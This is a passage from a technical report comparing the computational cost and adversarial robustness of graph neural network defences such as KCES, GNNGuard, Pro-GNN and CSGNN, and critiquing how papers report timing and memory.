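Users can also combine defences. Jia and colleagues ran KCES on Cora before six other methods, including GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN, and found that it generally maintained or improved their accuracy. They give no running times for the combinations. On PubMed, KCES takes about four seconds to score the edges, so running it before GCN-Jaccard should take between seven and eight seconds in total. They did not report this combination's accuracy on PubMed, which is needed to judge whether it belongs on the frontier.

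### Putting a price on wrong predictions

An exchange rate needs a formula for the expected cost. A simple one is

c·t + ℓ·N·[p(1 − A) + (1 − p)(1 − B)],

where t is the running time, c is the price of a second of computation, N is the number of nodes to classify and ℓ is the loss from one wrong label. The graph is under attack with probability p. A is the accuracy under attack and B is the clean accuracy.

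The price of computation is easy to find. *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's rental prices for three graphics cards in December 2023, which range from $0.81 to $2.55 an hour. At the highest price, a run on PubMed costs about half a cent with KCES, 29 cents with GNNGuard and $5.20 with Pro-GNN. Memory affects the price only when a method needs a larger card. Pro-GNN, for example, needs 17.5 GB, so it does not fit on a 16 GB card.

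These amounts are tiny compared with the likely loss from wrong labels. KCES takes four seconds longer than AirGNN, which adds 0.3 cents to the cost. It correctly classifies about 260 more papers than AirGNN without an attack, and about 320 more with one. KCES is therefore the better choice if a wrong label costs more than about a thousandth of a cent, whatever the probability of an attack.

Clean accuracy can matter much more than computation. AirGNN is 0.87 points less accurate than the GCN on the unattacked graph, which is about 172 extra mistakes. At one cent each they cost $1.72, while AirGNN's extra computation costs a hundredth of a cent. If a defence loses d points of clean accuracy and gains g points under attack, and computation is nearly free, it is worth using when

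p > d / (d + g).

For AirGNN under Metattack this threshold is 2.2%, and for GNNGuard it is 3.2%. KCES and GCN-Jaccard had slightly higher clean accuracy than the GCN, so they have no such threshold, though these differences are within the spread between runs.

The threshold depends on which attack the user expects. Metattack with a 25% budget can change about 11,000 edges, which few real attackers could do. Under DICE, AirGNN's gain is much smaller, so the threshold rises to a 38% probability of attack. Bahi argues that real attackers may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges, so robustness is a central concern in some applications but more theoretical in others. Creating false links between accounts on a social network is easy, but inserting citations into other people's published papers is much harder.

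Fixed exchange rates between time, memory and accuracy also rule out NoisyGNN as the best choice on PubMed. Compared with the GCN, it takes an extra 0.35 seconds and 224 MB for each point of accuracy gained, while GCN-Jaccard takes 0.03 seconds and 0.2 MB. Any rates that justified NoisyGNN's one-point gain would therefore favour GCN-Jaccard's 38-point gain even more. NoisyGNN makes sense only under hard limits that exclude both GCN-Jaccard and AirGNN.

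### The same defences on Cora and Squirrel

The table below combines the training times and robustness results that Ngo and colleagues reported in separate tables for nine defences. Each percentage is the share of targets misclassified when an attacker changes one edge after the model has been trained, averaged over seven attacks.

| Defence | Cora, training | Cora, misclassified | Squirrel, training | Squirrel, misclassified |
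|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyGNN | 0.77 s | 23.7% | 1.78 s | 57.4% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 1.24 s | 20.8% | – | – |
| GNNGuard | 1.91 s | 7.4% | 5.42 s | 31.4% |
| GARNET with a GCN | 2.56 s | 18.9% | 3.45 s | 13.0% |
| RobustGCN | 3.95 s | 26.8% | 2.24 s | 26.3% |
| ElasticGNN | 5.03 s | 22.5% | 10.67 s | 15.6% |
| GRAND | 6.46 s | 16.3% | 28.94 s | 4.4% |
| GCORN | 54.99 s | 22.3% | 130.53 s | 18.1% |
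| RUNG | 130.52 s | 18.6% | 46.06 s | 1.7% |

A lower misclassification rate means a better defence. The original tables report misclassification as the attacker's success and print the highest rate in bold, so a reader who skims them could mistake NoisyGNN, with 57.4% on Squirrel, for the best defence when it is the worst.

On Cora, GNNGuard is the most robust defence and only NoisyGNN and GCN-Jaccard train faster, so these three form the Pareto frontier for training time and robustness. RUNG takes 68 times as long to train as GNNGuard, and attacks on it succeed against two and a half times as many targets.

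On Squirrel the order of robustness reverses, with 1.7% for RUNG and 31.4% for GNNGuard. The frontier consists of NoisyGNN, RobustGCN, GARNET, GRAND and RUNG. GARNET is both faster and more robust than GNNGuard on Squirrel, so a user who had picked GNNGuard for its results on Cora would have done better with GARNET. Linked pages in Squirrel, as in Chameleon, are often dissimilar, which does not suit GNNGuard.

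There are reasons to be careful with the Squirrel figures. One of GNNGuard's two entries may be a copying error, because its rate and spread are identical to two decimal places for attacks before and after training, while every other defence's rates differ. RUNG's advantage is smaller when the attack comes before training, where its rate is 13.6%. Since the attacks targeted only correctly classified nodes, the 1.7% does not measure how accurate RUNG was before the attack.

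NoisyGNN is the only defence on both frontiers, simply because it is the fastest of those listed. On Squirrel, the same seven attacks misled an undefended GCN on 38.9% of targets, compared with 57.4% for NoisyGNN. The table has no training time for the GCN, but it is unlikely to be slower than NoisyGNN, which adds random noise to a similar model. Including the GCN would therefore probably remove NoisyGNN from the Squirrel frontier, which is a good reason to include the undefended model in any such comparison.

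Ngo and colleagues' results for PubMed conflict with those of Jia and colleagues. Ngo and colleagues found a misclassification rate of 3.8% for GNNGuard and 28.5% for GCN-Jaccard, hardly better than the undefended GCN's 30.6%. In Jia and colleagues' tests, GCN-Jaccard was slightly more accurate than GNNGuard under both Metattack and Nettack. The two studies used different attacks and targets, but the settings may also have contributed, because Ngo and colleagues chose GCN-Jaccard's by clean accuracy, which can favour a threshold that deletes few edges. Which of these two defences looks better can therefore depend on the paper a user consults, whatever rule they use to weigh cost against robustness.

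### Whether cost matters on a small graph

Someone could object that this weighing is unnecessary on small graphs. The slowest defence on Cora trains in 131 seconds, which costs nine cents at $2.55 an hour. If even a few wrong labels cost more than that, the user should ignore cost and choose the most robust defence.

This is sound advice for someone who trains once, already knows the right settings and has a graph that will stay small, as a historian classifying a fixed archive of papers could. But even then, a slow defence is seldom the better choice. On Cora, GNNGuard is both faster and more robust than RUNG. On PubMed, KCES is 14 points more accurate than Pro-GNN and takes less than a thousandth of the time. The exception is Squirrel, where RUNG takes 17 seconds longer than GRAND but reduces misclassification from 4.4% to 1.7%.

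The argument is weaker when training has to be repeated. Pro-GNN takes just over two hours on PubMed, so an operator who needs a new model every hour cannot use it on one card, however little the computation costs. At the same hourly price, daily training for a year would cost about $1,900 with Pro-GNN and $1.65 with KCES, excluding any hyperparameter search. The larger sum is no longer negligible, though it may be acceptable if the defence prevents expensive mistakes.

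Searching for a defence's settings multiplies the computing time, even on Cora. With the configurations and average training times of Ngo and colleagues, one search takes 7.8 hours for RUNG and a minute and a half for GNNGuard. Measuring robustness to poisoning takes longer still, because the model must be retrained for each target. Seven attacks, five budgets, five data splits, three runs and 50 targets require 26,250 training runs, which would take GNNGuard 14 hours and RUNG 40 days on one card. Using several cards would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

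Readers also use results on small graphs to choose methods for larger ones, but relative running times can change with graph size. RUNG takes 68 times as long as GNNGuard on Cora and 970 times as long on PubMed. The order can also change. ElasticGNN takes twice as long as GARNET on Cora but a third as long on PubMed. A difference of a few seconds on Cora may therefore be unimportant in itself but still be a sign of a larger one on bigger graphs, and interpreting it requires timings on at least two sizes of graph. Ngo and colleagues note that even ogbn-arxiv is small by industry standards.

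### Comparing training time with attack time

The rules so far count only the resources the defender uses. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, propose comparing these with the resources the attacker uses. In cryptography, a system counts as broken if an attack on it takes relatively little time. Meyers and colleagues apply this idea to image classifiers and call a model broken if training it takes more resources than making it fail.

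Their score is

training time per sample / expected time until the attack causes a failure.

A score above 1 means the attacker has the advantage. The price of computation cancels out of the score because both sides are assumed to use similar hardware.

To estimate the expected time to failure, they borrow survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Let S(t) be the probability that the model has not yet failed after t seconds of attack. The expected time is the area under this curve,

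E[T] = ∫ S(u) du,

from zero to the longest time observed in the experiments. An accelerated failure time model then estimates how each property of the model or the attack stretches or shortens the curve. If a property doubles survival time, for example, the defended model has the same chance of surviving 20 seconds as the original had of surviving 10.

Meyers and colleagues fitted such models to tens of thousands of experiments. They trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, with 18 to 152 layers, and tested them with four simple defences against several attacks. The defences added noise to the training images, added noise to the outputs, rejected uncertain predictions or reduced the precision of the input. No defence consistently improved on the undefended model. Deeper networks survived slightly longer, but mainly because each prediction took longer. Every configuration did very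 badly against FGSM and PGD.

Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes the score as a way to reject vulnerable architectures early. An attack that succeeds in milliseconds is a good reason not to spend days testing a model further. However, the score has several weaknesses as a rule for choosing between defences.

Scoring a defence by how long an attack takes rewards slow predictions. If a defender adds a one-second delay to every prediction, an attack that has to query the model takes longer and the score improves, although the same altered images still fool the model. RobustCRF makes 31 model calls per prediction, so it could make such an attack take about 31 times as long, yet it added only 0.03 points of accuracy under PGD on Cora. An attacker with a copy of the model could also remove the delay or plan the attack on a faster model.

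The score also penalises defences that take long to train. Adversarial training with ten attack steps on images takes about 7.7 times as much computation as ordinary training. Suppose it lowers an attack's success rate from 100% to 50%. The attacker then needs two attempts per success on average instead of one, which doubles the expected attack time. The score still gets almost four times worse, because training time grew more than attack time. A user who cares about wrong predictions would probably welcome a defence that prevents half of them. Meyers and colleagues left adversarial training out of their experiments because of its running time.

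Dividing training time by the number of samples is also questionable, because the defender has to complete the whole training run, while an attacker may need only one success. The two papers also define the time per sample differently. The first divides total training time by the number of samples, and the follow-up study divides it by the number of epochs as well. Taken literally, this makes the second score 50 times lower for a model trained for 50 epochs, which can easily move it across the threshold of 1.

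A rough version of the score for GNNs shows the effect, using the times and success rates that Ngo and colleagues measured for FGA with one edge change. The time per success is the time per attempt divided by the success rate, excluding the time to train the model on which the attacker plans the changes. That model's setup time stands in for the GCN's training time, which Ngo and colleagues do not report separately.

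| Model | Graph | Training | Time per successful attack | Score, whole training run | Score, per training node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Cora | 0.73 s | 0.026 s | 28 | 0.10 |
| GNNGuard | Cora | 1.91 s | 0.11 s | 18 | 0.07 |
| GCN | PubMed | 1.86 s | 0.77 s | 2.4 | 0.001 |
| GNNGuard | PubMed | 4.39 s | 7.6 s | 0.6 | 0.0003 |

If the test uses training time per node, even the undefended GCN passes easily, although FGA misleads more than a quarter of its targets with a single edge. If it uses the time for the whole training run, GNNGuard counts as broken on Cora but not on PubMed. The main reason is that one FGA attempt takes 38 times as long on PubMed, where it has to process a much larger dense matrix. A more efficient attack program could therefore make GNNGuard count as broken on PubMed too, even if it misled no more nodes.

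The assumption of similar hardware is also doubtful. A criminal with a laptop has far less computing power than a government with a data centre, and the score can be adjusted for this only if the defender knows who is attacking. How often each side must repeat its computation also matters. One training run can serve millions of predictions, while many attacks on images have to start again for each image. On a graph, though, a single global attack can lower accuracy across all nodes.

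Finally, the measured survival time depends on the experiment. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are not the fastest possible, so the real time to failure may be shorter. For a very robust model, the measured time can instead be too short, because the calculation stops at the longest time observed even if the model never fails.

The follow-up study shows that models can survive longer without being more robust. It compared three graphics cards using FGSM attacks, and models trained on the cheapest card survived about 20% longer than those trained on the most common one. But the attack had reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing on all three sets of images. Meyers and colleagues included prediction time as a separate variable to separate a card's speed from its other effects. Even so, a model that takes slightly longer to attack is no more useful if it still ends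 up guessing at random.

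## How papers report cost on Cora, PubMed and larger graphs

Any rule for weighing resource use against robustness needs comparable figures, which papers on defences seldom provide. The table below gives one published figure for the resource use of each of nine defences. FGAI, a defence by Hu and colleagues not discussed earlier in this report, is for GNNs that use attention (learned weights on the neighbours). It keeps both the predictions and the attention weights stable when the graph changes slightly.

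| Defence | Year | Quantity reported | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARNET | 2022 | end-to-end time | 40 minutes, ogbn-arxiv |
| CSGNN | 2023 | one training epoch, one inference pass | 9.24 ms and 5.96 ms, Cora |
| Adversarial training with LR-BCD | 2023 | one training epoch | about 10 s, ogbn-arxiv |
| NoisyGNN | 2024 | mean training time | 2.41 s, PubMed |
| FGAI | 2024 | estimated time for 200 epochs | 20 minutes, ogbn-arxiv |
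| RobustCRF | 2024 | mean inference time | 16.40 s, graph not named |
| RGMoE | 2025 | complexity bound, no timing | linear in the number of edges |
| ProGAP | 2026 | total running time | 10.11 s, PubMed |
| KCES | 2026 | preprocessing plus 200 epochs | 6.40 s, PubMed |

Only the figures for CSGNN and LR-BCD training use the same unit, and they come from graphs of very different sizes. Converting CSGNN's time per epoch into a total training time requires the number of epochs, which Eliasof and colleagues do not list among their settings.

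Four of the papers describe their measurements in enough detail for a closer comparison.

| Defence | Graphs timed | Memory given | Graphics card | Undefended model timed | State of the graph during timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyGNN | Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, PolBlogs | no | Tesla V100 | none | not stated |
| CSGNN | Cora | yes | RTX 3090 | none | not stated |
| FGAI | Amazon-Photo, Coauthor-Physics, ogbn-arxiv | yes | V100 | GAT | not stated |
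| KCES | PubMed | yes | RTX A6000 | GCN, GAT | attacked by Metattack, 10% budget |

All four papers report standard deviations for accuracy but none for time or memory. On Cora, NoisyGNN trained in 1.29 seconds and RobustGCN in 1.16, but without standard deviations, readers can't tell whether that difference is more than variation between runs.

Three of the four papers put their cost figures in an appendix. *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, which introduced NoisyGNN, claims in its abstract that the method achieves good robustness with little added time, but the table in its appendix has no undefended GCN, so it cannot show how much time the noise adds. Jia and colleagues measured both on PubMed and reported 2.68 seconds for NoisyGNN and 2.30 for a GCN, which supports the claim.

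### Which competitors researchers time

How fast a defence looks depends on which competitors it is timed against. Eliasof and colleagues timed CSGNN only against Pro-GNN and a version of CSGNN that leaves the graph unchanged. Pro-GNN is a natural choice because it also learns a new graph, but Mid-GCN came closer to CSGNN in accuracy. Under Metattack with a 25% budget on Cora, CSGNN scored 74.5%, Mid-GCN 72.9% and Pro-GNN 69.7%. Mid-GCN is a GCN with a different filter and probably trains much faster than Pro-GNN, so timing it would have been a harder test.

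The NoisyGNN paper reports training times for four other defences, but its discussion focuses mainly on GNNGuard, the slowest. The next table shows these times alongside the defences' accuracies under Metattack with a 10% budget, which the paper reports separately.

| Defence | Cora, time | Cora, accuracy | PubMed, time | PubMed, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyGNN | 1.29 s | 74.5% | 2.41 s | 73.3% |
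| GCN-SVD | 1.39 s | 71.5% | 4.60 s | 81.1% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 1.93 s | 76.7% | 12.27 s | 67.4% |
| RobustGCN | 1.16 s | 70.7% | 34.19 s | 65.2% |
| GNNGuard | 28.52 s | 74.7% | 731.26 s | 84.1% |

The NoisyGNN paper acknowledges that GCN-SVD takes about as long as NoisyGNN, but argues that NoisyGNN defends better. This is true on Cora, but on PubMed GCN-SVD is nearly eight points more accurate and takes 2.2 seconds longer, so most users would prefer it. NoisyGNN is also no longer faster than GCN-SVD when both defences use the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. With a GIN on PubMed, NoisyGNN took 7.86 seconds and GCN-SVD took 6.33.

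GNNGuard took 731 seconds to run 300 epochs, or about 2.4 seconds per epoch. This is close to the 2.1 seconds that Jia and colleagues measured, and far slower than the program that trained GNNGuard on PubMed in 4.39 seconds. Both comparisons therefore probably used a slow implementation of GNNGuard, which makes any other defence look better.

Hu and colleagues' cost table compares FGAI with Pro-GNN, GCN-SVD and GNNGuard, but their accuracy tables compare it only with the undefended model, adversarial training and layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden vectors. The tables therefore show that FGAI is faster than the three graph defences on small graphs, but not whether it is more robust.

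| Method | Amazon-Photo | Coauthor-Physics | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 30 s, 1,000 MiB | 1 min, 4,000 MiB | 2 min, 4,000 MiB |
| GAT, adversarial training | 50 s, 1,200 MiB | 10 min, 6,000 MiB | 15 min, 12,500 MiB |
| GAT with FGAI | 60 s, 1,300 MiB | 10 min, 6,000 MiB | 20 min, 16,000 MiB |
| Pro-GNN | 10 min, 6,000 MiB | 10 min, 8,000 MiB | out of memory |
| GCN-SVD | 20 min, 6,000 MiB | 20 min, 8,000 MiB | out of memory |
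| GNNGuard | 25 min, 1,000 MiB | 25 min, 1,000 MiB | out of memory |

The caption calls all these values "estimated", and some are hard to believe. The table lists GCN-SVD at 20 minutes on Amazon-Photo, which has 7,650 nodes. The NoisyGNN paper reports 4.60 seconds for GCN-SVD on PubMed, which has more than twice as many nodes, using the same type of GPU and more epochs. The values for Pro-GNN seem too low instead. Coauthor-Physics has 34,493 nodes, so its dense adjacency matrix is three times the size of PubMed's. Yet the table gives Pro-GNN less than a tenth of the time and half the memory that Jia and colleagues measured on PubMed.

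Hu and colleagues attribute GNNGuard's resource requirements to its use of the dense matrix. On Coauthor-Physics, that matrix alone would take about 4,500 MiB, four and a half times the memory reported in the table. The matrix may have been in main memory, but then the GPU column omits most of the memory the method needs.

Researchers do not always choose slow competitors. Jia and colleagues included AirGNN and GCN-Jaccard, which are faster than KCES. Xue and colleagues say in their introduction that ProGAP reduces the running time on PubMed from 22.85 seconds to 10.11, a factor of 2.3. They could have reported a factor of 5.3 if they had chosen GPR-GAE, which takes 53.46 seconds.

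### Small graphs and claims about scale

Hu and colleagues state that FGAI needs at most 150% of the memory of the undefended model. Their table gives 130% for Amazon-Photo and 150% for Coauthor-Physics, but 400% for ogbn-arxiv. The extra time also grows, from twice GAT's time on Amazon-Photo to ten times on the two larger graphs, so timing only the smallest graph would have understated it.

FGAI's cost table is the most informative of the four about scale because it covers three sizes of graph. Eliasof and colleagues tested CSGNN's accuracy on both Cora and PubMed but report its times only for Cora. On PubMed, CSGNN and Pro-GNN were practically tied under the strongest Metattack, with 86.6% and 86.8% accuracy, so the choice between them there would depend mainly on cost.

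Jia and colleagues say they profile methods on PubMed because heavy ones such as Pro-GNN can still run there. A second, larger graph would show how the faster methods behave at scale. The paper's supplement partly addresses this by reporting KCES's preprocessing time on graphs of several sizes, but that does not replace a comparison with other defences on a large graph.

The NoisyGNN paper describes ogbn-arxiv as a test on a larger dataset, but it too uses only part of the graph, with 31,971 nodes. It tests only feature attacks on this subgraph and does not time the defence on it.

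### Costs and accuracies from different experiments

CSGNN's cost table lists accuracy beside time, which is rare and useful, but the two seem to come from different networks. The times are for a two-layer network. The accuracy, 74.46% under Metattack, matches the four-layer result in a separate experiment on depth, where two layers reached 71.88%. By the paper's own time bound, doubling the layers doubles the work, so the four-layer network would need about 18 milliseconds per epoch instead of 9.24. It would still be about 90 times as fast as Pro-GNN. The two-layer network that Eliasof and colleagues timed is only 2.2 points more accurate than Pro-GNN, whereas the accuracies in the table differ by 4.7 points.

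KCES reports its costs and accuracies at different attack budgets, which is a milder mismatch. For PolBlogs, the NoisyGNN paper gives a training time of 5.17 seconds for GCN-Jaccard but no accuracy, because the nodes have no features for the method to compare.

Two papers' gains may not be comparable even if they use the same attack, budget and graph. For example, Eliasof and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both report accuracies on PubMed under Metattack with a 25% budget.

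| Model | Accuracy, Eliasof and colleagues | Gain | Accuracy, Jia and colleagues | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.5% | – | 46.1% | – |
| GCN-SVD | 82.7% | 7.2 | 82.8% | 36.7 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 83.7% | 8.2 | 84.2% | 38.1 |
| Pro-GNN | 86.8% | 11.3 | 72.1% | 26.0 |

The two edge-removal defences reach nearly the same accuracy in both papers, but their gains over the undefended GCN differ by about 30 points between the papers because that GCN does much worse in one of them. Eliasof and colleagues used attacked graphs published by Pro-GNN's developers, so the two papers probably report results on different attacked graphs. GCN-Jaccard's accuracy gain per second would differ roughly fivefold between the papers even if both reported identical times.

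Pro-GNN's accuracy differs by almost 15 points between the two papers. KCES beat it by 14 points in Jia and colleagues' tests, but Pro-GNN's result in the other paper is as high as KCES's. Its weaker result may be due to the difficulty of tuning a method that trains for two hours, or to differences in the attacked graphs. There is much stronger evidence that KCES is faster than that it is more accurate.

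### Work done before the clock starts

None of the four tables of computational requirements includes the hyperparameter search. CSGNN has 13 hyperparameters, including separate learning rates for the node vectors and the graph. Eliasof and colleagues analysed 350 training runs from an automatic search on Cora under a single attack. If each run lasted 200 epochs, the search would take 11 minutes at CSGNN's published speed. The same number of runs would take nearly 33 hours with Pro-GNN.

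FGAI's settings also change from graph to graph. One weight in its training objective is 100,000 on four graphs and 10,000,000 on ogbn-arxiv. Hu and colleagues explain why the weights must be large but do not say how many values they tried. NoisyGNN needs less tuning because its developers kept the learning rate and number of epochs fixed and adjusted only the amount of noise.

ProGAP has another possible hidden cost, the training of its edge detector on a large graph. If the published total excludes this, and the detector takes P seconds to train and then serves n graphs, the true time per graph is

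10.11 + P/n

seconds. ProGAP beats the 22.85-second method only if n is greater than P/12.74. A detector that takes an hour to train would have to serve 283 graphs of PubMed's size, while one that takes a minute would need only five. The missing number therefore determines whether ProGAP saves time for a user with a single graph.

### A benchmark for a different threat

*GraphIP-Bench* (2026) shows that fuller reporting is feasible. It reports peak memory and total time on ten datasets, with the spread in time over three random seeds. Readers can see how time and memory use change between graphs, and whether a difference in time exceeds the variation between runs.

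This paper's figures cannot fill the gaps in the tables above because its defences are for model theft, in which someone sends queries to a trained GNN and uses the answers to train a copy. A typical defence is a watermark, a hidden pattern of behaviour that lets the owner recognise the copy. A watermark can work perfectly without making the model any harder to mislead with false citations.

Three seeds are also too few to estimate spread well. If running times follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the one measured from three runs. Three runs are enough to distinguish six seconds from 415, but not 1.16 seconds from 1.29. For short runs on Cora, ten or twenty repetitions would take less than a minute.

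### Why one cost indicator is not enough

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) argued in *Green AI* that researchers should treat efficiency as a criterion alongside accuracy. They describe the cost of a result as

cost ∝ E · D · H,

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training set and H is the number of experiments used to choose the settings. Papers on graph defences mostly report something close to E · D, or a single epoch's share of it, and leave out H. For CSGNN, H could multiply the cost by 350.

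Schwartz and colleagues recommend reporting the number of floating-point operations, because elapsed time depends on the machine and on what else it is running. They acknowledge that this count ignores memory and can vary between implementations of the same model. Both problems matter for graph defences. A count derived from GNNGuard's formula would be the same for the program that took four seconds and the one that took seven minutes, so only a count taken from the running program could show any wasted work.

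*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) warns against relying on any single indicator of efficiency, because the common ones (number of parameters, number of operations and speed) can rank the same models differently. For instance, sharing weights between layers reduces the number of parameters but not the number of operations. A model that selects a few experts from many has many parameters but uses comparatively few operations per input. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the available indicators.

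Updating the graph in CSGNN adds only nine learned parameters per layer, but it raises the time per epoch from 3.29 to 9.24 milliseconds and memory use from 891 to 1,623 MB. It also raises accuracy by 4.2 points under Metattack and 1.4 under Nettack. RGMoE, by contrast, has many parameters because it stores many experts, but it limits computation by selecting only a few of them for each node.

Reporting several indicators does not settle which defence is best, and users can miss the number that matters to them in a long table. But researchers can't know who will use their work, so they do better to publish all the indicators than to combine them into a single score.

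### A report that allows comparison

The example below applies these recommendations to CSGNN on Cora. All published values come from Eliasof and colleagues, and "missing" marks information a reader would still need.

| Entry | CSGNN on Cora |
|---|---|
| Graph | largest connected part, 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges |
| Data split | 10% training, 10% validation, 80% test |
| Hardware | one RTX 3090 with 24 GB |
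| Network timed | 2 layers, 64 numbers per node |
| State of the graph during timing | **missing** |
| Training, one epoch | 9.24 ms |
| Number of epochs | **missing** |
| Settings searched | 13; 350 runs in one analysis, total **missing** |
| Inference, one pass | 5.96 ms |
| Memory | 1,623 MB; whether this is the peak is **missing** |
| Spread of time and memory | **missing** |
| Time and memory of an undefended GCN | **missing** |
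| Clean accuracy | 84.1 ± 0.3%; GCN 83.5 ± 0.4% |
| Accuracy, Metattack, 25% budget | 71.9% with 2 layers, 74.5% with 4; GCN 47.5% |
| Adaptive attack on CSGNN itself | **missing** |
| Attacks that add nodes | about 49%, down from 73.8% without an attack, on another version of Cora |
| Cost on a larger graph | **missing** |

The published entries imply a gain of 24.4 points for the two-layer network under Metattack. Calculating the extra training time needed for that gain would require the number of epochs and a timing for a GCN. The version of CSGNN that leaves the graph unchanged is only a partial substitute for the GCN, because it is a different and more robust model.

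Eliasof and colleagues trained CSGNN on a clean graph, then tested it on graphs where an attacker had added nodes, and they state that its performance suffered badly. The row with this result belongs in the report even though it is unfavourable, because a user who expects fake accounts rather than fake links would need it more than any of the timings.

Most of the missing entries would take little work to fill in. A GCN trains on Cora in about a second, so timing it ten times alongside CSGNN would take less than a minute, and stating the number of epochs requires no computation. PubMed's dense matrix has 63 times as many entries as that of the Cora graph used here, so a single timing there would show how quickly the time needed to update the graph grows. The adaptive attack would take much more work. Eliasof and colleagues tested CSGNN on the graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had published,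 but those attacks target other defences. An attack on CSGNN itself would have to account for how it rewrites the graph at every layer, and the comparable attack on GCN-SVD took three days to develop.
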